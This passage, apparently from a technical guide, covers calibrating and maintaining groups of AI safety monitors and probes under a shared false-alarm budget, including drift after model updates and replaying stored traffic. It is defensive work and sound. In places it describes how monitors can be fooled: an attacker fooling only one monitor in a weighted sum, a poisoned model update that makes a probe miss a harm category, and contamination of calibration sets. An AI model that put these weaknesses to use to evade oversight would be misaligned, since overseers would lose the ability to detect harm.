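The number of firing patterns doubles with each monitor, so with more than a handful of monitors it is easier to train one small model on all the scores to predict the probability of harm. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* points out that this probability always rises with the likelihood ratio, so ranking exchanges by either gives the same order. The training data can contain a much larger share of harmful exchanges than real traffic, because this changes the probabilities but not their order.

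Such a model can also correct for scores that don't rise steadily with the evidence. For example, a prompted monitor might give its top score mainly to violent fiction and a slightly lower one to carefully disguised requests. *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (Medlock and Oppenheim, 2020) shows how to check for this. If loosening the threshold further ever yields more detections per additional false alarm than before, a simple threshold on that score isn't the best rule.

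A combined decision is more demanding than separate thresholds because the developer needs enough harmful examples to learn how the scores behave together, and has to recalibrate the whole rule when any one monitor changes. With a weighted sum, a very low score from one monitor can also cancel a high score from another, which helps an attacker who has learned to fool only one of them. Keeping a strict separate threshold on each monitor limits that risk but uses some of the false-alarm budget.

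### Few known cases of harm

A developer may have millions of harmless exchanges but only 200 confirmed harmful ones. B's 3 points would then come from six exchanges and C's 15 points from 30. The 95% ranges are about 1 to 6.5 points for B and 10 to 21 for C. C clearly adds more in total, but 200 harmful exchanges are too few to tell which monitor adds more per false alarm.

Doctors have the same difficulty with rare diseases. *Newborn screening for Tyrosinemia type 1 using succinylacetone* is a review of a blood test for an inherited disorder. It includes four screening studies, which together covered 856,671 people and found eight true cases. Nobody had followed up the babies who tested negative, so there was no way to calculate what share of cases the test detected.

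*Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* explains that when two tests both miss a case, researchers may never learn it existed, which can bias their measured detection rates. If the developer knows only about harm that A, B or C flagged, its test set contains 86 of every 100 harmful exchanges. A then seems to catch 81% instead of 70%, and A and C together seem to catch 99%. B and C can still be compared fairly, since the missing cases inflate both by the same proportion. But a new monitor that catches the other 14 would seem to add nothing. The developer should therefore run a new monitor silently on live traffic and have people review what it flags before judging its value.

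### Test sets unlike real harm

Staff or contractors wrote the attacks in many test sets, and the mix may differ from what real users send. Suppose all 15 points that C adds to A come from one kind of harm, such as requests split across several messages. If that kind makes up 20% of the test set but only 5% of real harm, C adds only 3.75 points in real use for its 0.4%. Loosening A to 0.6% would then be a better choice if A's extra catches are of the other kinds, since it would add 4.75 points for 0.2%.

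The developer should measure detection separately for each kind of harm and repeat the selection with several plausible mixes of harms. It can also leave one kind of attack out of training and tuning to see how the group of monitors handles something new. Kramár and colleagues did this with harmless traffic, testing their probes on long ordinary conversations left out of training. If nobody knows the real mix, the developer can maximize detection of whichever kind of harm the group catches least often. Iyer and Bilmes describe this extension and another that handles several budgets at once, such as one for blocked replies and one for reviewers' cases.

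### Redundant monitors as backup or confirmation

B adds little while A is working, but a developer may still want to keep it as a backup. If A fails, detection falls from 85% to the 30% that C catches alone. If B replaces A, detection falls only to 82%, and the combined false-alarm rate stays at 0.8%. Until then, B can run without raising alarms so that its threshold stays up to date. B is a weaker backup against deliberate attacks if it shares A's base model, because a prompt that evades one may also evade the other.

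A second monitor can also confirm the first one's alerts. In medical testing, acting when either test is positive is called the "believe the positive" rule, and requiring both is "believe the negative". *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the sum of the two detection rates minus 100% as a lower limit for detection under the second rule. For A and B, that limit is 38%. Requiring both to alert catches 65%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Detection is well above the limit because the two monitors catch so many of the same cases.

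B is still a poor choice for confirmation, since it repeats three-quarters of A's false alarms. A good confirming monitor catches the same harm as the first but raises different false alarms. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on production traffic, a probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, but the system refused only 0.05%, or about 1 in 110 of the exchanges the probe had flagged. The probe's false alarms used computing time, but they counted against the refusal budget only if the combined score was also high.

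### Unequal severity and reserved shares

Counting every harmful exchange equally favors monitors for common harms. A developer can instead weight each kind of harm by its severity and maximize the weighted total of harmful exchanges caught.

Particle physicists at CERN's LHCb experiment already divide a shared limit in a similar way. Their software has to reduce about 30 million collisions a second to about 1 million, using many overlapping filters that each look for certain kinds of event. Evans, Fitzpatrick and Horswill (2025), in *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger*, tuned 16 thresholds across 35 filters under one limit on the number of collisions that pass at least one filter. For 80 kinds of event, they minimized

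sum of weight × (1 − share kept / largest share achievable)²,

where the largest share achievable is what the filters would keep if that kind of event had the whole limit to itself. Because of the square, one serious loss counts more than several small ones. Keeping 60% of what is achievable for one kind of event is as bad as keeping 90% for 16 kinds.

The tuned thresholds kept about 30% more of one large class of events and about 70% more of two others than the hand-set thresholds did, at a lower total rate. Tuning is likely to be less reliable for AI monitors, because the physicists had around 100,000 simulated examples of each kind of event, and particles don't change their behavior to avoid a filter, as an AI might.

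Even with the square, the tuning gave little to events that are hard to detect, because loosening their filters gained little. The physicists also excluded some filters from the tuning and kept them at a fixed rate. A developer can do the same for rare, severe harms by reserving a minimum share of the budget before dividing the rest.

Suppose monitor D detects requests for help with making a dangerous pathogen, and the service receives one real request a year. D catches 60% of such requests at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. If the service has 100 other harmful exchanges a day, using that 0.05% to loosen A instead would catch about one more of them each day. Reserving it for D therefore catches an average of 0.6 pathogen requests a year but misses about 365 other harmful exchanges. The reserved share is worthwhile if a pathogen request is at least 600 times as serious as a typical exchange among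 those missed. Many developers would accept that tradeoff for a harm that could kill thousands of people.

Giving pathogen requests a weight of 600 or more would in theory have the same effect as reserving a share, but the developer's logs may contain no such requests, in which case D's measured value would be zero at any weight. With a reserved share, the developer can judge D on a test set that experts wrote for this harm, and give D the lowest false-alarm rate at which it reaches a chosen level of detection.

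D should be on from the start of the stepwise procedure, so that any false alarms it shares with other monitors count only once.

If every team can claim that its harm is severe, reserved shares will turn back into separate budgets. A developer can guard against this by reserving a share only for a named harm, with a detection target and an estimate of how many other harmful exchanges the service will miss because of the reservation.

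## Rechecking overlap after model updates and traffic changes

An update can change which exchanges set off the ten monitors without changing how often each monitor fires. In the original example, all ten fire together on 0.08% of harmless exchanges, and each fires alone on another 0.02%. Suppose that after an update, all ten fire together on only 0.02%, and each fires alone on another 0.08%.

| | Before | After |
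| --- | --- | --- |
| False-alarm rate of each monitor | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Alerts per million harmless exchanges | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged exchanges per million | 2,800 | 8,200 |
| Combined false-alarm rate | 0.28% | 0.82% |
| Alerts per flagged exchange | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Charts of each of the ten monitors' alerts and of total alerts would all be flat, although false alarms now affect nearly three times as many exchanges. The combined rate is still under the 1% budget because the thresholds follow a Bonferroni split. If the developer had calibrated the monitors jointly and let each fire on 0.36% of exchanges, the same loss of overlap would have raised the combined rate from 1% to 2.9%.

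### What makes the overlap change

Replacing a shared base model can change every monitor built on it. Moving only some monitors to a new model may reduce their overlap with the others, which keep the old model's mistakes. Retraining several classifiers on the same new labels may increase overlap. Overlap also changes with traffic. It rises when a popular prompt template sets off every monitor and falls when a new coding product sets off only one.

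Such changes often show up first in the flag rates of individual monitors. For example, one of Anthropic's internal monitors went from flagging 0.3% of traffic to 1% after a version change. A team that sees such a jump will probably tighten the threshold until the monitor is back within its allowance. The rate then looks normal again, but the monitor may be flagging different exchanges than before.

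For prompted monitors, the model version can matter more than the instructions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had several models rate 24 research papers. Versions of the same model line differed by 43 to 79 percentage points in the share of papers they accepted, while changing the prompt or software moved a single version's share by at most 25 points. An update's effect is also hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five version changes in models that grade essays and found no consistent direction in their effects, even within one model family.

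Sometimes the developer doesn't know that the version has changed. In one part of his experiment, Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. For 36 of those, the only sign was a field in the response that named the model. A monitoring log should therefore record the model that answered as well as the one requested.

### A test of frozen probes after model updates

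In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested how updating a model changes the false-alarm rate of a probe that reads it. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and ran the same probes and thresholds on the updated model. They counted an update as damaging if the false-alarm rate at least doubled or at least halved.

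The study covered 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion parameters. Two were tested on two datasets, making 18 cases in total. The first group had six updates from a base model to its chat version, in the Mistral, Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, and one from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The second group had four new releases of chat models, such as Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, and five steps in the training of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3.

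| Group | Cases | Rate at least doubled | Rate at least halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly base model to chat version | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Chat releases and training steps | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Eleven of the 18 cases were therefore damaging. The groups also differed in how the model received the prompt, so the kind of update may not explain why the first group did worse. Only six cases were damaging with thresholds set for a 5% rate instead of 1%.

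The largest increase in false alarms came from updating Mistral 7B to its chat version, which raised one probe's false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe's scores rose for both harmful and harmless prompts, so it also caught more of the harmful ones, 79% compared with 40% before. Between two versions of the Mistral chat model, the false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its former level, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%.

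None of this showed up in *AUROC*, a common measure of accuracy, which changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It depends only on how the prompts rank, so if an update adds the same amount to every score, AUROC stays the same even if many more harmless prompts now pass the threshold.

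Shire and Kim were testing criteria from Duan (2026), *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Duan defined a big drop as a fall of at least 0.05 in a probe's AUROC, and an operational failure as a final AUROC below 0.70. Duan tested four kinds of probe on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training run. Fine-tuning caused a big drop in 43% to 54% of combinations, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused one in 1% to 3%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with big drops in 57% of combinations, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar.

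None of Shire and Kim's 18 cases was stale by Duan's criteria. The two sets of results are compatible, because an update can worsen the ranking, the false-alarm rate or both. But AUROC fell much less in Shire and Kim's fine-tuning tests than in Duan's, and Shire and Kim could not explain why. A developer should therefore measure both the ranking and the false-alarm rate at the threshold it uses.

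The studies also differ on repairs. Duan mapped the new model's activations back toward the old ones, which repaired all 111 stale combinations by an AUROC standard. When Shire and Kim tried this with one kind of map, the false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts worked much better, bringing the average rate to within 2% of its target in the nine cases of the first group.

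Neither study measured overlap, because each probe ran alone. But one of Shire and Kim's results suggests how overlap could change unnoticed. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-alarm rate rose by 17% on ordinary harmless prompts but more than doubled on 250 safe prompts written to sound dangerous. Prompts like these are likely to set off several monitors, so shared false alarms may change a lot even when each monitor's own rate stays fairly steady.

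### Replaying stored traffic

Before an update goes live, the developer can run the old and new versions of every monitor on the same stored set of harmless exchanges. This separates the effect of the update from day-to-day changes in traffic. The developer should then:

1. Compare each monitor's false-alarm rate at the old threshold.
2. Re-set any threshold that no longer gives the intended rate.
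3. Count the flagged exchanges and the alerts per flagged exchange at the new thresholds.
4. Read a sample of the exchanges on which the verdict changed.

Step 1 is a good but imperfect test for damage. By counting false alarms on stored prompts across 156 combinations of update and layer, Shire and Kim detected 94% of the damaging changes and cleared 89% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria detected only 2% of the damaging changes.

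For step 2, *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a way to keep a score's meaning the same across releases. Each release gets its own conversion table, fitted to its scores on harmless data, so that a converted score of 0.5 always corresponds to a 0.1% false-alarm rate and 0.7 to 0.01%. In a test on credit-card transactions, the actual rates were within 2.3% of their targets for target rates down to 0.1%. The conversion keeps each monitor's false-alarm rate steady but doesn't preserve the overlap between monitors, so the developer still needs step 3.

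The number of flagged exchanges can stay the same after an update even if the monitors flag different ones. For example, if the ten monitors originally flag 112 of 40,000 exchanges, and the new versions clear 60 of those and flag 60 others, the total is still 112. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language model systems, measures the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions, which here would be 120 / 40,000, or 0.3%. Some of the changes may be improvements, but all 120 exchanges are worth reading.

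Some verdicts would change even without an update. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) ran the same judges twice on the same items. Depending on the judge, between 2.7% and 38% of the decisions about which items belonged in the top 30% changed on the second run. The developer should therefore also run the old version twice and compare the changes after the update with the changes between those two runs.

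The stored set also needs protection from contamination. In Shire and Kim's tests, adding ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000 pushed the 1% threshold above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. For the ten monitors, 400 such exchanges in a set of 40,000 could do the same to thresholds jointly calibrated to a 1% budget. The developer should restrict who can add to the set and have people read its highest-scoring exchanges.

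Replaying known harmful exchanges also helps, because a monitor can start missing one kind of harm while its false-alarm rate stays the same. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled the model update and tried to make a probe miss one category of harmful prompts. The attack succeeded for one of three categories, in three of five attempts, without changing AUROC or the estimated false-alarm rate enough to raise an alarm. Testing the probe on a small labeled set of harmful prompts from each category revealed all three successful attacks, but Shire and Kim added that test after seeing the attacks.

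### Running new monitors silently

A fixed set slowly goes out of date, so *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fresh sample too. The easiest way to get one is to run the new version on live traffic alongside the current monitors, recording its scores without letting it block anything or send anything to reviewers. Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system this way.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) shows how quickly a silent run can reveal a problem. It describes a system that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabrication, such as the same stock sentence repeated many times. On its first day on live traffic, the check fired on a star-rating field shared by about ten content sources. The field was supposed to repeat, so the false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers changed the rule to ignore short rating fields, and the check then ran for 26 days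 without firing. The offline test had produced no false alarms, but it included only four harmless cases, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem.

The silent run has to use the same exchanges as the existing monitors and last long enough to cover weekly patterns and the main products.

### Tracking 45 pairs without constant false alarms

Alerts per flagged exchange is a good first number to track because it summarizes the whole group of monitors. If each monitor's alert rate stays the same, a fall in this number means the monitors overlap less, and a rise means they overlap more. The developer should calculate it on harmless traffic only, since real attacks would also raise it.

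Pairwise odds ratios help identify which monitors changed. When the common part in the ten-monitor example falls from 0.08% to 0.02%, the odds ratio for every pair falls from about 20,000 to about 310. If instead the odds ratio changes only for the nine pairs that include a particular monitor, that monitor is the likely cause.

Ten monitors form 45 pairs, so some odds ratios will seem to change by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, the developer should expect about two false findings per check, and if the pairs were independent, there would be a 90% chance of at least one. Dividing the 5% by 45 gives a level of 0.11% for each pair, so a change has to be about 3.3 standard errors from zero, instead of 2, to count as significant. Yang used a related correction, Holm's, when testing pairs of monitors for correlation.

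The standard errors have to allow for repeated alarms from the same account. Suppose the developer compares 40,000 harmless exchanges from before the change with 40,000 from after it. If all alarms are independent, the drop from 20,000 to 310 is about six standard errors on a logarithmic scale, which is clear evidence of a change. If the alarms come in groups of four from the same account, the standard error doubles and the drop is only about three standard errors, just short of the corrected limit. Resampling by account, as described earlier, accounts for this grouping automatically.

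Checking every day also makes a false finding more likely, because each check is another chance of one. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated the common practice of testing for a change at the 5% level after every new observation. Testing this way raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative keeps a running total that starts at 1 and grows when the results depart from what the developer expects. If nothing has changed, the chance that the total ever reaches a given value is at most 1 divided by that value, however often the developer checks it. Tracking 45 pairs for both increases and decreases in overlap requires 90 totals. Raising an alarm only when one of them reaches 1,800 keeps the chance of ever having a false alarm to at most 90 / 1,800, or 5%. If the developer's estimate of the old co-firing rate is slightly wrong, a total may eventually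 reach the limit even if nothing has changed, so the developer should allow a small margin around the estimate.

### Telling an update from a change in traffic

Updates and traffic changes often happen together, for example when a company launches a product with a new model. To separate their effects, the developer can run the old and new versions of the monitors on harmless samples of both the old and the new traffic. Suppose the combined false-alarm rate was 0.28% with the old versions on the old traffic and is now 0.82% with the new versions on the new traffic. Testing the old versions on the new traffic and the new versions on the old traffic shows whether the increase came from the updates, the traffic change, or both.

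| Cause of the increase | Old versions, new traffic | New versions, old traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The update | 0.28% | 0.82% |
| The traffic | 0.82% | 0.28% |
| The new versions react to something found only in the new traffic | 0.28% | 0.28% |

The developer should make the same comparison for alerts per flagged exchange, because the combined rate can also rise when the monitors' individual rates rise. Results will often fall between the rows. For example, if the old versions flag 0.4% of the new traffic and the new versions flag 0.6% of the old traffic, both the model update and the traffic change contributed.

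Yang's experiment included a version change that could easily have been mistaken for a difference in traffic. The substitute model answered 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection but only 32% in another, so comparing the collections without checking which model had answered would have mixed up the effects of the model and the tasks.

The method requires access to the old versions, which a developer can't count on if an outside company hosts the model. During the research for *LLM Judges as Raters*, a provider restricted access to one of the models under study. The researchers found out within hours because they regularly ran a fixed set of prompts. A developer that has stored the old verdicts can still fill in three of the four combinations. If the new versions behave on the old traffic as the old versions did, the update alone did not cause the increase. But the developer can't tell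 whether the traffic alone did without running the old versions on the new traffic.

Li used the same logic to tell whether a model judge or the product it rates has changed. The judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of human-labeled answers. Changes in the product can't affect those answers, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 fixed answers, one re-scored for every five new items, the method detected a real change of judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 fixed answers, one re-scored for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

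Sets of that size are far too small to measure how often rare false alarms overlap. A developer with such a small set should use it to track the monitors' average scores, where changes are easier to see, and measure the overlap on a much larger set.

### Limits that trigger recalibration

Regardless of what the charts show, a replay should follow a new base model, edited instructions, new training labels, a changed threshold, or a change in which monitor passes exchanges to another. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) also recommends retraining safety classifiers with every model update, after finding that small simulated changes in a model's representations could make the classifiers fail. Shire and Kim's results suggest that retraining is often unnecessary, since the probes in their 18 cases still ranked prompts well and mostly needed new thresholds. They studied real releases, which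 are probably a better guide to ordinary updates than simulated changes are.

Traffic can change without any such event, so the developer also needs numerical limits. With a 1% budget and a weekly sample of 40,000 harmless exchanges, it could use the following:

| Result of the weekly check | Action |
| --- | --- |
| Monitors flag more than 440 exchanges | Tighten the thresholds immediately, then recalibrate |
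| Monitors flag 401 to 440 | Score a larger sample within days |
| A pair's odds ratio changes by more than the corrected limit | Read the exchanges that cause the change |
| Monitors flag fewer than 200 | Recalibrate when convenient, since half the budget is unused |

The limit of 440 is two standard errors above the budget if the alarms are independent. If the true combined rate were exactly 1%, a developer using this limit would recalibrate unnecessarily about once a year. A developer that used the 95% upper bound described earlier would start at about 367 flagged exchanges, so it would almost never cross the limit by chance.

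The developer can also work out how much overlap it can afford to lose. The combined rate stays within the budget as long as

alerts per flagged exchange ≥ sum of individual false-alarm rates / budget.

If the ten monitors run at 0.1% each, the right-hand side is 1. Every flagged exchange has at least one alert, so no loss of overlap can put the monitors over budget. At 0.36% each, the right-hand side is about 3.6, which is the number of alerts per flagged exchange at calibration, so any loss of overlap would put them over budget. At 0.29% each, it is about 2.9, and the overlap can fall by a fifth before the developer has to act.

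General alarms for unusual traffic are less useful as triggers. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested one on a safety classifier by gradually adding new kinds of harmful requests. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, but typically only after the new requests made up about 11.5% of traffic. A harmless template that a monitor always flags could exceed a 1% false-alarm budget long before it reached that share. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic. Shire and Kim had a similar problem with a general statistical test for changes in a probe's scores. The test detected 97% of damaging updates but also reacted to 46% of the others.

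### Thresholds to use in the meantime

Until the developer has enough data to recalibrate, it can return to a Bonferroni split or keep joint calibration with a safety margin. The table compares both options with leaving the ten monitors at their jointly calibrated thresholds. The detection figures use the same bell-shaped score distributions as before.

| Temporary setting | Rate allowed to each monitor | Harm each monitor catches | Combined rate if the overlap is unchanged | If the common part falls to a fifth of each monitor's alarms | If no alarms overlap |
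| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.36% | 62% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Margin: aim for 0.5% combined | 0.18% | 53% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Bonferroni split | 0.10% | 46% | 0.28% | 0.82% | 1.0% |

The Bonferroni split is the safest choice for users, but each monitor catches 16 fewer of every 100 harmful exchanges. With the margin, each catches nine fewer, but false alarms still exceed the budget if most of the overlap disappears. The margin is reasonable if the replay found little change and the developer could tolerate a 1.8% false-alarm rate for a few days. The Bonferroni split is better after a new base model or a large product launch, because the old overlap may no longer apply.

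These figures hold after an update only if the developer resets every threshold using the new scores. Otherwise, a change like the one in Mistral 7B could raise each monitor's false-alarm rate fifteenfold, even under a Bonferroni split.

A service with a million exchanges a day can collect a sample of 40,000 in about an hour, although a sample spread over a week would represent its users better. If all ten monitors catch the same harm and the service receives 100 harmful exchanges a day, using the Bonferroni split for that week would miss about 112 harmful exchanges that the calibrated thresholds would have caught. A service with 10,000 exchanges a day needs at least four days to collect the same sample, and clustered alarms could extend that to several weeks.

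If a monitor runs on a separate model, the developer can avoid the gap by keeping the old version in use until the new one's thresholds are set, which means running both versions for a while. This doesn't work for probes, because they use the internal activations of the model that is serving users. Their thresholds have to be set before the new model is deployed.
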